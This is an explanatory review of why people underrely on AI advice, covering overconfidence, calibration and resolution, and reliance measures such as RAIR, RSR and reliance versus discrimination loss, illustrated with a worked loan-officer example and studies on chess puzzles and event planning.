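# Distrust and Underreliance in Explainable AI: How Overconfidence Leads People to Reject Good Advice

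## AI advice, explanations and trust

Explainable AI (XAI) is artificial intelligence that provides information about how or why it arrived at its output. In medicine, law and many other fields, AI systems recommend an answer and a person makes the final decision. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), this is the most widely used arrangement in research and in practice. The person can accept the AI's advice when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance, or keep their own wrong answer when the advice is right, which is underreliance. One of the main causes of underreliance is overconfidence, the belief that one's own judgment is better than it is.

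A loan officer's work can illustrate underreliance, and *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a pair of experiments on explanations and self-knowledge, also uses a loan officer as an example. She reads each application and predicts whether the applicant will repay. An AI trained on the bank's past loans makes its own prediction from the same facts. Suppose she is right about 70 applicants in 100 and the AI about 80, and she is right about 8 of the 20 the AI gets wrong. The AI is then right about 18 applicants she gets wrong. If she always knew which prediction to trust, she would get 88 right, more than either alone. She underrelies each time she sticks to her own answer on one of those 18.

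### Two ways of working with an AI

In many experiments on AI advice, a person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced this judge-advisor design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study advice between people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used it with AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. In one of their trials, a participant reads a short profile of a stranger (with details such as age, education and occupation), predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. She then sees an AI's prediction with a written reason, and has to pick out the features the reason mentioned to show that she read it. Finally, she makes another prediction and rates her confidence again.

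The design is useful because it records the loan officer's first answer. If she gave only a final answer, and it agreed with the AI, nobody could tell whether the advice had changed her mind or she had thought so all along. The drawback is that stating a first answer may itself make her less willing to change it.

In delegation, the other common set-up, the person hands a case to the AI without first seeing its answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German real estate agents, who priced apartments, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay. For each case, they chose between predicting themselves and delegating to the AI, whose predictions stayed hidden until the end. The real estate agents could not take back a delegated case. They also had to make their own prediction for each delegated case, though it didn't count towards their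 bonus, so they could not save time by delegating.

An officer deciding whether to delegate a case to an AI hasn't seen its answer, so she can only compare how well she expects to do with how well she expects the AI to do. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, propose a simple rule that a person should do the task if she is certain of the answer and delegate it if she is not. They argue that she loses nothing by giving away a case she could not have solved. That is true, but the rule also covers cases she would probably have solved. An officer who is 75% sure about an applicant is uncertain, so under the rule she would delegate, but she would lose by delegating to an AI that is right 60% of the time on applicants like him. The rule also depends on how accurately she judges what she knows.

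People can also refuse to delegate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act, and cites earlier evidence that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

The most common explanations list feature contributions, which show how much each fact about a case pushed the prediction up or down. A popular method for computing them is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying but gives one applicant 60%. Two facts account for the gap, his low income and his being new to the bank. If income is taken into account first, it lowers the prediction from 80% to 74%, and his being new then lowers it to 60%. In the opposite order, his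 being new lowers it from 80% to 70%, and income lowers it to 60%. SHAP averages each fact's effect over the possible orders, so income contributes −8 points (the average of −6 and −10) and being new contributes −12 (the average of −14 and −10), which add up to the gap of 20 points. A loan officer would see something like "low income −8, new client −12".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts, ideally as small as possible, that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had the applicant in mind rather than the loan officer. Someone who wants to contest a refusal, or do better next time, can use this information without understanding how the model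 works internally.

Explanations can also point to similar cases ("of the five past applicants most like this one, four defaulted") or give written reasons ("he is new to the bank and earns little for a loan of this size, so repayment is doubtful"). Written reasons may be based on another kind of explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba, for example, computed the three features with the largest SHAP contributions and had a language model describe them in a few plain sentences, which gave the model less room to invent reasons. Some systems also state rules. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared rules, similar cases, feature contributions and counterfactuals in a loan-approval task with 288 people.

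All these examples are local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's overall logic, for instance that being new to the bank lowers predicted repayment by about 12 points across all applicants. *Knowing (Not) to Know* used plots as global explanations, one for each feature, with the feature's value along the bottom and its effect on the prediction up the side. Research on delegation largely has to use global explanations, because a local one would reveal the answer that the set-up hides. Most other studies use local explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 69 studies with local explanations, four with only global ones and nine with both. Feature importance appeared in 58 studies, and counterfactuals in eight.

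None of these explanations guarantees that a prediction is correct. They describe the model, which may have learned a pattern that held in the old loans by accident. For example, "New client −12" accurately describes how the AI computes its predictions even if new clients repay as well as anyone else.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person relies on advice when she lets it determine her decision. Trust leads people to intend to rely on a system, and they act on that intention unless something else intervenes. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it because she has no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

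Distrust is the expectation that the AI will fail or mislead. Most work on AI treats it as the low end of a single scale, with trust at the top. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, draw on research about trust between people to argue that trust and distrust are related but separate. The loan officer may expect good advice about salaried applicants and bad advice about the self-employed, and so both trust and distrust the system. Her distrust may be justified. A new colleague who has never seen the system has little trust in it, but no distrust either.

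People can reject an AI's advice without distrusting the AI. Suppose a loan officer correctly believes that an AI is right 80% of the time. The AI predicts that an applicant will default, but she is 90% sure that he will repay, so she overrules it. This would be sensible if her confidence were accurate, but when she is 90% sure, she is right only 65% of the time. She rejects good advice because she overestimates her own accuracy, so more evidence that the AI is right 80% of the time would not change her mind.

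Peters and Visser cite an early finding by Lee and Moray that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Fügener and colleagues found little or no bias against the AI among their participants, who still delegated badly because they could not judge their own abilities. People can also follow a system they distrust, as an officer with a long queue of applications might.

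### Misuse and disuse

The distinction between overreliance and underreliance is older than modern AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse." As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when its automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe disuse by some paper-mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

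Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. For example, suppose 20 loans in 1,000 default, and a warning system catches 18 of them but also flags a tenth of the 980 good loans. It then produces 116 warnings, of which 98 are false. An officer who stops reading the warnings is right that most of them are false, but she also misses the 18 correct ones.

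Later papers, including *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), equate disuse with underreliance and misuse with overreliance. The terms match closely but not exactly, because disuse often meant habitually leaving a machine switched off, whereas experiments with AI advice can count underreliance case by case. An officer may consult the AI on every application and still underrely on it if she rejects its advice on the applicants where she needed it. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than she is.

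### Confidence, calibration and resolution

The officer has to estimate both sides of that comparison. Her estimate for her own side is her self-confidence, which is how likely she thinks she is to be right, either about one applicant or about a whole batch.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated person makes predictions with 70% confidence, about 70% of them turn out right. For a whole task, researchers often use a simpler measure, which is expected performance minus actual performance. In an example from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a real estate agent who expects to price 75% of apartments correctly and manages two out of four is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

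Resolution is how well confidence separates the cases a person gets right from those she gets wrong. Lee and See use "calibration" and "resolution" to describe trust in a machine, but here they describe confidence in oneself. A person can be well calibrated and still have poor resolution. Three hypothetical officers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each assess ten applicants and get seven right. They also have advice from an AI that they know is right 80% of the time.

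| Officer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | If she or he follows whichever is more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | Takes the AI's advice every time |
| Ben | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | Keeps the seven right answers, takes advice on the other three |
| Carla | 90% | 90% | 90% | Keeps all ten answers, including the three wrong ones |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide when to overrule the AI. Ben is overconfident by 14.5 points but still takes the AI's advice whenever he needs it. Carla is overconfident and cannot tell her good predictions from her bad ones, so she rejects the AI's advice whenever it could have corrected her. Overconfidence does the most damage when people are also confident about the cases they get wrong.

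### Three forms of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" itself covers several things. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish three:

- Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. The officer believes that she got nine of ten applicants right, and she got six.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one is better than others. She believes that she is the best judge of credit in her branch, and half of her colleagues do better.
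- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Each month she names a range that she is 90% certain will contain her score, and over twenty months the score falls inside it only nine times.

Overestimation and overplacement are better treated as separate traits because they tend to move in opposite directions. People overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate it but think they did better. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. People have only a rough idea of how they did, so they combine it with what they expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so they rely more on their expectations when judging them.

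Suppose the officer and her colleagues all expect to get seven of ten applicants right, but the batch is hard and they each get four. If she gives her expectation a weight of 0.4 and her impression of how it went a weight of 0.6, she estimates her own score at 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.2. For her colleagues she gives the expectation a weight of 0.7, so she estimates their score at 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1. She overestimates her own score by more than a point, yet believes she did worse than everyone else. Hard batches are the most worrying for AI advice because she needs help most on them and also overrates her own answers most.

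Moore and Healy compared people with other people, but an officer who wrongly ranks herself above the AI makes much the same mistake as one who overplaces herself among her colleagues. Confidence in a single case is harder to classify. If she is 95% sure about each applicant in a set but right about 70% of them, she both overestimates her performance and is too sure of what she knows, and researchers cannot tell the two errors apart. Moore and Healy ask people about their score over a whole set of questions so that they can measure the two separately.

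## How underreliance and overreliance are measured

People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI tended to follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. To measure reliance as behaviour, researchers compare a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer with the correct answer.

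Suppose the loan officer works through a new batch of 100 applications, and she and the AI each predict whether the applicant will repay or default. She is correct on 65 before she sees the AI's advice, and the AI is correct on 80. She keeps her answer when the AI agrees with her and sometimes switches when it disagrees.

| Who is right at first | Applications | What the officer does | Right in the end |
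|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | Keeps her answer | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Switches in 10 | 10 |
| Only the officer | 10 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 73 |

With the AI's help she gets 73 right, more than the 65 she would have got alone but fewer than the 80 she would have got by always following the AI. If she had always known whether to trust herself or the AI, she would have got 90. She falls 17 short of that, 15 from keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right and 2 from giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong. She therefore loses far more correct answers to underreliance than to overreliance, but some common measures make overreliance look like the bigger problem.

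### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The officer's is 77%, because she and the AI initially agreed on 65 of the 100 applications and she switched to its answer on 12 more. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Hers is 12 out of 35, or 34%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both measures in an experiment with logic questions.

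An officer who ignored the AI completely would still have an agreement fraction of 65%. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. She would get everything right if she overruled it exactly when it was wrong, but only a third right if she overruled it only when it was right.

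Some researchers, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, skip reliance and only check whether a person does better with the AI than without it. The officer passes that test by eight applications, even though she rejected 15 pieces of advice that would have corrected her. (For numerical answers, such as the price of an apartment, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's.)

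### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take the truth into account:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The officer's is 10/25 = 0.40.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where her first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The officer's is 8/10 = 0.80.

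A person who always made the right choice would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues treat that as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors are random and nobody could spot them.

The two rates determine how many applications the officer gets right, which is 55 + 25 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. Raising her RAIR by 0.1 would add 2.5 correct decisions, while raising her RSR by 0.1 would add one. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. At her current RSR, the officer would need a RAIR above 0.68 to meet that standard.

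Both rates leave out the 65 applications on which she and the AI agreed from the start. If they both predict that an applicant will repay and she keeps that prediction, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude such cases for the same reason. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that it matters ethically whether an AI's advice led someone into a mistake or she would have made it anyway. But the AI's agreement may have stopped the officer from looking again at the ten applications they both got wrong, and neither rate would measure that effect.

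If a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases too, because neither answer was worth relying on. He and colleagues used questions with four options, so they also reported accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of all disagreements that end in a right answer. For the officer, this is 18 out of 35, or 51%.

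RAIR and RSR need to be read together because either rate alone can mislead. An officer who switched to the AI's advice at every disagreement would have a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR but a lower RSR.

The sum of RAIR and RSR shows how well a person can tell when to switch. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.70, which add up to 1. The officer's add up to 1.20, so she does somewhat better than chance.

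The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment did poorly by this test. They judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the 100 people who got advice without explanations had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. This means they switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right, so they mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues took the low RAIR as a sign of severe underreliance. They also took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which the similar switching rates don't support.

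When an AI is usually right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), such a score rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when the AI's advice came with reasons, but there was no evidence that the reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong.

RAIR and RSR can also be based on very few cases. He and colleagues gave participants six questions at a time and made the AI's advice wrong on two of them. A participant's RSR for one set therefore depended on two answers at most, and it could not be calculated if the participant first got both questions wrong. Schemmer and colleagues got more cases by choosing 16 reviews so that their AI, which was normally 86% accurate, was wrong on eight. This made the rates more precise, but it also reduced the AI's accuracy in the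 study to the level of chance.

### How the simpler rates reverse the result

Many researchers use simpler rates that don't require a first answer. They measure overreliance as how often a person's final answer is wrong when the AI is wrong, and underreliance as how often the final answer is wrong when the AI is right.

The AI was wrong about 20 applications, and the officer ended up wrong about 12 of them, so her overreliance is 60%. It was right about 80, and she ended up wrong about 15 of those, so her underreliance is 19%. A bank that saw only these figures might conclude that she trusts the AI far too much and train her to be more sceptical, which would lead her to reject even more good advice.

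She had already made ten of the 12 errors before she saw the advice, which is why the overreliance figure is so high. The underreliance figure is so low because the 80 cases include 55 that she had already answered correctly without the AI's help.

There is even a third way to calculate the rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, give formulas that divide both kinds of error by the number of initial disagreements. The officer's behaviour is the same in every row of this table:

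| What researchers divide by | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases of right advice, or of wrong advice | 15 of 80 (19%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Cases where only the AI, or only the officer, was right at first | 15 of 25 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All initial disagreements | 15 of 35 (43%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |

The middle row shows 1 − RAIR and 1 − RSR. Only the last row keeps the true ratio of 15 errors to 2, because its two figures have the same denominator.

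The 60% in the top row is the share of the AI's mistakes that the officer fails to catch. A bank that employs her to catch them would still want to know this share, but it doesn't measure how often the AI's advice caused her to make a mistake.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in the research. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition of reliance to the same experiments often find that most of the loss in performance comes from people accepting wrong advice.

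### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Another weakness of all the rates that separate the two errors is that they are based on how decisions turned out. An officer who rejects advice that proves right counts as underrelying, even if rejecting it was sensible at the time.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "outcome-graded reliance" for judging people's reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right, and objects to this approach with two examples. In the first, an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but one defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. In the second, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she is plainly right to follow the AI, but she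 would count as overrelying on the rare occasions when it errs.

Fok and Weld propose grading a person's strategy by whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's. If she knows only that the AI has been right more often than she has, her best strategy is to follow it every time, which means she can never be more accurate than the AI. She can do better if she knows where it tends to fail. Fok and Weld compare this to experienced photographers, who usually leave the exposure to the camera but override it in snow. The AI's answer can also help her decide when to rely on it. For example, if its predictions of default are almost never wrong, a loan officer can accept those and check only the others.

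Suppose that 24 of the officer's 35 disagreements with the AI concern salaried applicants and 11 concern self-employed ones, and that employment type is her only way to tell good advice from bad. The AI is right about 20 of the 24 salaried applicants but only 5 of the 11 self-employed ones. Her best strategy is to follow the AI on the salaried applicants and keep her own answer on the self-employed ones. She does keep her own answer on all the self-employed applicants, but also on half of the salaried ones. She switches to the AI's answer on the other 12 salaried applicants, and the AI is right about ten of them.

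The 100 applications, the RAIR and the RSR are the same as before, but the assessment of her reliance changes. All 12 of her switches were sensible, including the two from a right answer to a wrong one, so she didn't overrely. It was also sensible to keep her answers about the self-employed applicants, including the five that were wrong. Her only mistake was to keep her answers about 12 salaried applicants, even though she happened to be right about two of them.

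The results of this approach depend on whose estimates of accuracy researchers use. An overconfident officer may believe that she judges salaried applicants better than the AI does. If researchers used her estimates, they would conclude that she was following the right strategy and miss her underreliance. To detect it, they have to use her real accuracy and the AI's, which they can estimate only from many similar cases. Fok and Weld warn that a person and an AI may do worse together if the person misjudges how their accuracies compare.

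Grading the strategy also casts doubt on the "severe" underreliance in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. Participants without explanations were right about 55.5% of the reviews on their own, and the AI was right about 50%, so when they disagreed, the participant was right slightly more often. Anyone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by never switching to the AI's answer, which means a RAIR of zero. Accuracy fell slightly, to 53.9%, once participants had seen the advice. They couldn't have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the AI was and they got feedback on only two practice reviews. With an ordinary set of reviews, ignoring the AI would have been a mistake.

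Fok and Weld would rather researchers measured overall performance than reliance. They imagine Avery, who can identify 80% of a set of images alone, and Blake, who can identify 50%. Both get advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see at once whether it is right. Each follows the AI when it is right and otherwise answers alone, so Avery gets 82% and Blake 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, though Blake still gets nearly half the images wrong. But a researcher who measured only performance would not know whether the loan officer gets 73 because she follows the AI too little or because she follows it in the wrong cases.

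### Relying too little or choosing the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues separate these two problems. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. This is the same measure as the switch fraction. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. She underrelies if she chooses the AI's answer less often than the ideal decision-maker does, and overrelies if she chooses it more often.

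The ideal decision-maker in the loan example would switch on all 24 salaried applicants and none of the self-employed. That gives 55 + 20 + 6 = 81 right answers, eight more than the officer. To find out where she loses those eight, Guo and colleagues would ask how well the ideal decision-maker could do with only 12 switches, as many as she made. Using all 12 on salaried applicants gives ten right answers. Not switching on the other 12 salaried applicants gives two more, and not switching on the self-employed gives six, so the total is 55 + 10 + 2 + 6 = 73.

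The officer got exactly that many right, so she has no discrimination loss, which is the number of correct answers lost by switching in the wrong cases. Her reliance loss, the number lost by switching too rarely, is 81 − 73 = 8. A colleague with the same first answers who switched 24 times at random would get about 75 right. He would have no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of about 6. The officer might benefit from learning how accurate the AI is compared with her, whereas her colleague needs to learn where it tends to fail.

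Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

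In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. A reanalysis found that even the ideal decision-maker barely beat the AI alone, so the experiment gave people almost no chance to improve on it.

The method's weak point is the ideal decision-maker. If every case is a different text, researchers can't count how often the AI was right about similar cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they assume that the ideal decision-maker can foresee how each case turns out. For the lower bound, they group similar cases.

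The choice can change the diagnosis. With perfect foresight, the ideal decision-maker would get 90 of the officer's applications right, or 77 if it switched 12 times. The officer would then have a reliance loss of 13 and a discrimination loss of 4, even though she chose her switches as well as anyone could with the information she had. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results, so their discrimination loss may include some bad luck, but they report that grouping similar cases led to the same conclusions.

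Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can occur because a person misjudges when the AI is right or when she is right herself. Their method doesn't separate these two causes, so researchers also have to measure people's confidence to find out whether overconfidence is to blame.

### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 and found 22 that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. They left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their figures describe the field's more careful studies.

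Ten of the 22 used the simpler rates and ten used RAIR and RSR. The other two took an approach from Cabitza and colleagues, who classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including those where the first answer matched the advice. One category covers people who start with the right answer, see the AI confirm it and then change to a wrong one.

Researchers reported a rate called overreliance in 13 of the studies and one called underreliance in only eight, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field somewhat overlooks underreliance. But RAIR also measures underreliance. By their list, 17 of the studies measured underreliance in some form and 21 measured overreliance. The results are hard to compare because the rates have different denominators. If the officer had taken part in two of these experiments, her underreliance might have been 19% in one and 60% in the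 other.

In 20 of the studies, participants in at least part of the experiment answered once before they saw the advice, as RAIR and RSR require. Answering first can affect the results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. They found that people who answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance than people who saw the advice straight away, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

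Twenty of the studies tested lay people, often on tasks they had no experience with, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks had a fixed set of options with one correct answer. RAIR and RSR depend on that format, so they are much harder to apply when an AI writes a page of advice and the officer accepts half of it.

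## How confidence in oneself leads people to reject good advice

Overconfidence can make a loan officer reject good advice from an AI even if she doesn't distrust it. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens and how much worse it makes her decisions.

### From the first answer to the final one

When the officer predicts that an applicant will default, she also has a feeling of how likely she is to be right. *Knowing (Not) to Know* draws on psychology to explain this feeling. She can't check her answer against the truth, so she relies on indirect cues, such as how quickly the answer came to her, how familiar the case seems and whether anything about it surprised her. These cues let people notice many of their own errors without feedback, but they can also mislead. If she has turned down hundreds of similar applicants, she may decide quickly and feel sure, even though many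 of them would have repaid.

She then learns that the AI predicts repayment. One of them must be wrong, so she should now be less sure. Whether she keeps her answer or switches depends more on how certain she was at first than on whether she was right. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change*, participants judged which of two displays had dots moving in a direction closer to vertical and rated their confidence. They then saw a human or machine partner's answer and could change their own. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they changed it than either their accuracy or the difficulty of the task.

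### The arithmetic of rejection

Suppose the officer is right about 60% of applicants but feels 85% sure each time. The AI is right about 80% of them, and she knows it. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as accurate on the applicants she gets wrong as on the others. The table shows what happens with 100 applicants and what she expects to happen.

| | In fact | By her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
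| Only the AI is right | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% |
| Only the officer is right | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% | 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% |
| They disagree | 44% | 29% |
| Probability that the AI is right when they disagree | 32/44 = 0.73 | 12/29 = 0.41 |

She should switch to the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers. But she believes the AI is probably wrong in these cases, so she keeps her answer every time and gets 60 applicants right instead of 80. Her RAIR is zero, even though she estimates the AI's accuracy correctly.

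As long as she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she does best by following the AI every time, even if their errors aren't independent. The cases where both are right add equally to both scores, so the AI's 20-point lead must come from the disagreements, where it is right 32 times and she is right 12 times. If the same difficult applicants mislead them both, the figure of 0.73 changes, but the AI is still more likely to be right when they disagree.

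In this model, overconfidence therefore does harm only when it raises her confidence above the AI's accuracy. If she felt 75% sure, she would be overconfident by 15 points and would still switch every time. A better AI would not help her until its accuracy passed 85%, when she would start following all its advice.

Her beliefs also lead her to expect 29 disagreements, and she gets 44. She could infer from the surplus that she is less accurate than she thinks. But if she is certain that she is right 85% of the time and unsure about the AI, she can blame the AI instead. With her accuracy fixed at 85%, 44 disagreements would mean that the AI is right only about 59% of the time. She would then distrust the AI because she was overconfident, and researchers who surveyed her might wrongly identify distrust as the original cause of her rejecting its advice.

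Underconfidence produces the opposite error, leading people to rely on the AI too much even when they don't overestimate its overall accuracy. Suppose a colleague judges 85% of applicants correctly but feels only 60% sure of each judgment. Out of 100 applicants, he disagrees with the AI on 29. He switches to its answer every time because he believes it has a 0.73 probability of being right in these cases, when the true probability is 0.41. He corrects 12 wrong answers but gives up 17 right ones, so he ends up with 80 right instead of 85.

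People become gradually less likely to take advice as their confidence in their own answer rises. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence in each first answer from 1 to 5. In the 206 cases where they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports a similar pattern. Each extra point of confidence in the first decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, went with a 0.49-percentage-point lower chance of changing it.

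At that rate, feeling 85% sure instead of 60% would make the officer about 12 percentage points less likely to switch, so her overconfidence would make her miss about four of the 32 possible corrections. Even this estimate assumes that confidence causes people to switch less, but both results are correlations.

### Weighing oneself against the AI

The arithmetic assumes that the officer compares her own accuracy with the AI's. In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people make this comparison by subtracting their confidence in doing a task by hand from their trust in the machine, and tend to use the machine if the result is positive.

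The idea grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators ran the plant through faults, chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust and self-confidence. Lee built a model that tracked these ratings over time and included each operator's general leaning for or against automation. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Because it includes their general leanings, these figures overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain on their own.

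A simpler possibility is that people judge only themselves. The officer asks whether she is likely to get this applicant right, and she accepts help if the answer is no. Research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, suggests this account. *Knowing (Not) to Know* uses a theory in which confidence guides the decision to keep working on a problem, abandon it or hand it over. The theory allows for beliefs about the AI but doesn't require them. The rule of delegating whenever one is uncertain doesn't require them either.

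Both accounts predict that confident people reject more advice, so that finding alone can't separate them. Researchers would have to change how accurate people believe the AI to be while their self-confidence stays the same. Suppose an officer who judges only herself accepts help whenever she is less than 75% sure:

| Her confidence | The AI's accuracy, which she knows | If she weighs herself against the AI | If she judges only herself |
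|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | Keeps her answer | Keeps her answer |
| 85% | 95% | Switches | Keeps her answer |
| 65% | 80% | Switches | Switches |
| 65% | 60% | Keeps her answer | Switches |

The difference matters to a bank that wants to reduce underreliance. Proof that the AI is right 95% of the time would persuade an officer who compares her own judgment with the AI's, but not one who considers only how good her own judgment is.

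### Chess puzzles and event plans

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people's self-confidence determined whether they accepted an AI's suggestions, while their confidence in the AI did not.

In the experiment, 100 participants each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. For half of the participants, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other half started with the bad AI and ended with the good one. A good suggestion was the best available move according to a chess engine, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always put the player at a disadvantage.

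The experiment's measure of confidence makes the result hard to interpret. According to the description of the procedure in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023), participants rated how good they were at making chess moves in general, not how sure they were about the current move. They gave this rating just after learning whether their final move was good. A participant who had dropped a good move for a bad suggestion learned that her final move was bad, but not that her first choice had been good.

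Chong and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for such failures, which could trap them in a cycle of relying on a bad AI. The AI's performance therefore influenced what people accepted partly by changing their confidence in themselves. They may have lowered their self-confidence ratings partly because of failures that should have lowered their confidence in the AI.

The same laboratory got a different result when people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes both this study and the chess experiment. In the truss study, both kinds of confidence affected whether designers accepted the AI's input, but in opposite directions.

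Other research also supports the idea that people weigh themselves against the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people who thought a system was more reliable also tended to rely on it more. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then request advice that a language model had written.

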